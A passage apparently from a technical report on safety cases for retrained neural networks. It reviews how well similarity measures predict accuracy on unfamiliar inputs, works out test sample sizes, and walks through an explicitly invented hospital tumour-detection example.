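For a safety case, it matters whether networks that are similar on familiar inputs are also similarly accurate on unfamiliar ones. Ding and colleagues trained or collected sets of 100 networks that differed only in their seeds. Using familiar inputs, they measured how far each network's layers were from those of the most accurate network, then checked whether more distant networks also differed more in accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Procrustes distance is an older measure that rotates one network's values to fit the other's as closely as possible.

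| What differed between networks | Unfamiliar inputs | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed only | Sentences that punish reliance on shared words | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Seeds for all training | Sentences with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Seeds for all training | Sentences with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Seeds for all training | Corrupted photographs | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The measures were of some use when all the networks had started from the same trained weights, and almost useless for image networks trained from scratch. This may be partly because accuracy varied far more in the first test, from zero to nearly 60 per cent, which left a larger difference to detect. Newer measures do better, but still not well. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) combines several layers into one comparison and reaches 0.41 for antonyms and 0.20 for numbers. In the paper's tests on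 six architectures, the correlation between CKA and differences in *ordinary* accuracy ranged from −0.20 to 0.48.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) improves CKA's predictions for corrupted images by removing the similarity that comes from the inputs, since almost any network will represent two nearly identical photographs in similar ways.

Researchers can also compare networks one input at a time. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) found that networks' representations were less similar to each other for deliberately altered images than for ordinary ones, which might help a developer find inputs that need more testing. But *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports that on ImageNet, two networks' representations were more similar for images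 on which they gave different answers than for images on which they agreed. On this evidence, a developer has reason to add tests where similarity is low, but not to omit tests where it is high.

Agreement between outputs has a better record, at least for average accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) studied many networks on familiar and unfamiliar data. When accuracy on unfamiliar data rose linearly with accuracy on familiar data, agreement between pairs of networks usually followed the same line. Measuring agreement doesn't require correct answers, so a hospital could run several networks on its own unlabelled images, find the line, and estimate how accurate each network would be on them. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the method to large pre-trained models.

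The original paper doesn't claim that the pattern is universal. The method also has an important limitation for retraining. It estimates a network's accuracy on unfamiliar data from its accuracy on familiar data, so two copies with the same accuracy on familiar data get the same estimate. The copies in D'Amour and colleagues' study had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs but differed by several percentage points on pixelated ones.

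### How many test cases

None of these measures replaces fresh tests, so the developer needs to know how many to run. By Ladkin and Littlewood's formula, n independent cases without a dangerous error give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 cases. One dangerous error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need about 47,000 cases in total to support the same claim.

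Ten images of each of 3,000 patients do not count as 30,000 independent cases, because one patient with unusual anatomy may cause errors on all ten of their images.

The cases also have to be a random sample of those the network will process in use. Dong and colleagues distinguish tests that estimate reliability from tests that look for faults. The old network's known failures belong among the tests for faults. If the new network is tested on 500 of them, the developer can't count any passes towards the 30,000, and one failure in 500 doesn't mean the network will fail once in every 500 cases in use.

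A developer may instead want to show that the new network is not much worse than the old one. Suppose both miss 1 per cent of tumours, and the developer wants to rule out a worsening of 0.5 percentage points. With a separate sample for each network, the number of tumour cases per network is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the miss rate (0.01) and d is the largest acceptable worsening (0.005). The constant 1.645 limits the chance of passing a network that is 0.5 percentage points worse to 5 per cent, and 0.842 gives an equally good network an 80 per cent chance of passing. The result is about 4,900 tumours per network. If one X-ray in a hundred shows a tumour, a random sample would need about 490,000 images per network, so developers usually collect images of known tumours separately.

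An equally good network still has a one in five chance of failing this test. If the new network's true miss rate were 1.2 per cent, which is within the allowance, the test would need about 15,000 tumours per network to give it an 80 per cent chance of passing.

Testing both networks on the same cases is much cheaper. Cases that both detect or both miss don't affect the comparison, so the number needed depends on f, the share of tumours that exactly one network misses:

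n ≈ 6.18 × f / d²

If each network misses 1 per cent and they share 60 per cent of their misses, f is 0.8 per cent and n is about 2,000. The developer can test both networks on the same 2,000 tumours, whereas separate samples would take 9,800 in total. Even if the networks' misses were unrelated, about 4,900 shared tumours would be enough. The more alike the two networks' errors are, the fewer cases the developer needs to compare them, and this benefit doesn't depend on trust.

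### The hospital tool from start to finish

Lee and colleagues' diagnostic tool has been used safely for two years, and its successor has a new interface. Assessing the successor requires more detail, so the details that follow are invented. The tool marks suspected tumours on X-rays from two types of machine, and a doctor reviews every image. Over the two years, hospitals processed 200,000 images, one per patient, and 2,000 showed a tumour. The hospitals followed up every patient in a cancer registry and found that the old network had missed 20 tumours.

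The assessor first has to establish whether the weights are the same. If they are, and the number format hasn't changed, the 20 misses still apply to the network. But the good patient outcomes came from the network, the old interface and the doctors together. A new screen might make the marks easier to overlook, so the developer should have doctors read the same images on both screens before claiming that the old record applies to the whole tool.

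If the developer has retrained the network, the hazard list, the error limits, the test plan and the doctors' review procedure can carry over. The evidence about the data checks can also carry over if the images still come from the same two machines. The developer has to test the new network's misses, false alarms, confidence scores and response to altered images on the hospital's hardware. The developer also has to rerun every case that the old network is known to have failed.

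The 2,000 tumours in the archive are enough for the paired comparison, but the developer would probably also like to train on them. Any image used in training is useless as a test, so the developer should set the archive aside before retraining begins. The registry is also essential, because if hospitals had learned of tumours only when the old network marked them, the archive would contain none of its misses and the network would appear to have detected every tumour.

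Suppose both networks miss 13 of the 2,000 tumours, the new one alone misses another 9, and the old one alone misses another 7. The new network then misses 22 and the old one 20, so the new network's miss rate is 0.1 percentage points higher, with a standard error of √(9 + 7) / 2,000, or 0.2 points. The upper limit on the increase is 0.1 + 1.645 × 0.2, or 0.43 points, so the network passes.

The developer should then have a doctor review the nine negative flips. Suppose six are tumours partly hidden behind the heart, and the archive has only 60 tumours of that kind. The new network misses at least 10 per cent of them, although the overall comparison found almost no change. The original requirements should have set a separate limit for hidden tumours. If that limit were 1 per cent, the developer would have to improve the network and then show that it detects about 300 hidden tumours without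 a miss, which may mean collecting images from many more hospitals.

In the meantime, hospitals could run both networks and have the tool mark an image if either one finds a tumour. The tool would still mark every tumour the old network finds, and would miss only the 13 that neither network finds. But in the example with 1,000 X-rays, false alarms would rise from 40 to 54, and doctors who see more false alarms may pay less attention to each mark.

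If the improved network passes, hospitals can run it silently alongside the old one, so that doctors still see only the old results, and then release it at a few sites. The developer and the hospitals should agree in advance on what would make them withdraw it:

- The new network shows a serious fault that it had passed a test for.
- The registry reveals 18 or more misses among the first 1,000 tumours.
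- Someone changes the weights, the number format, the types of machine or the doctors' review without a new assessment.
- An audit finds that the old record left out serious misses, or that test images had leaked into training.

The limit of 18 is a compromise. If the true miss rate is still 1 per cent, the hospitals should expect about 10 misses in 1,000 tumours, and would reach 18 by chance only about 1.4 per cent of the time. If the rate has doubled, they have about a 70 per cent chance of reaching the limit. But 1,000 tumours take a year to accumulate, and the misses may take another year to appear in the registry.

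A quicker check is to keep the old network running in the background and ask a second doctor to look at every image on which the two networks differ. If the networks disagree on 4 per cent of images, that is about 11 images a day across all the hospitals. This check can reveal new mistakes within days, but it can't reveal tumours that both networks miss.

Hospitals can withdraw the new network quickly only if they still have a replacement. They should keep the old network and its interface working until the new one has its own track record.
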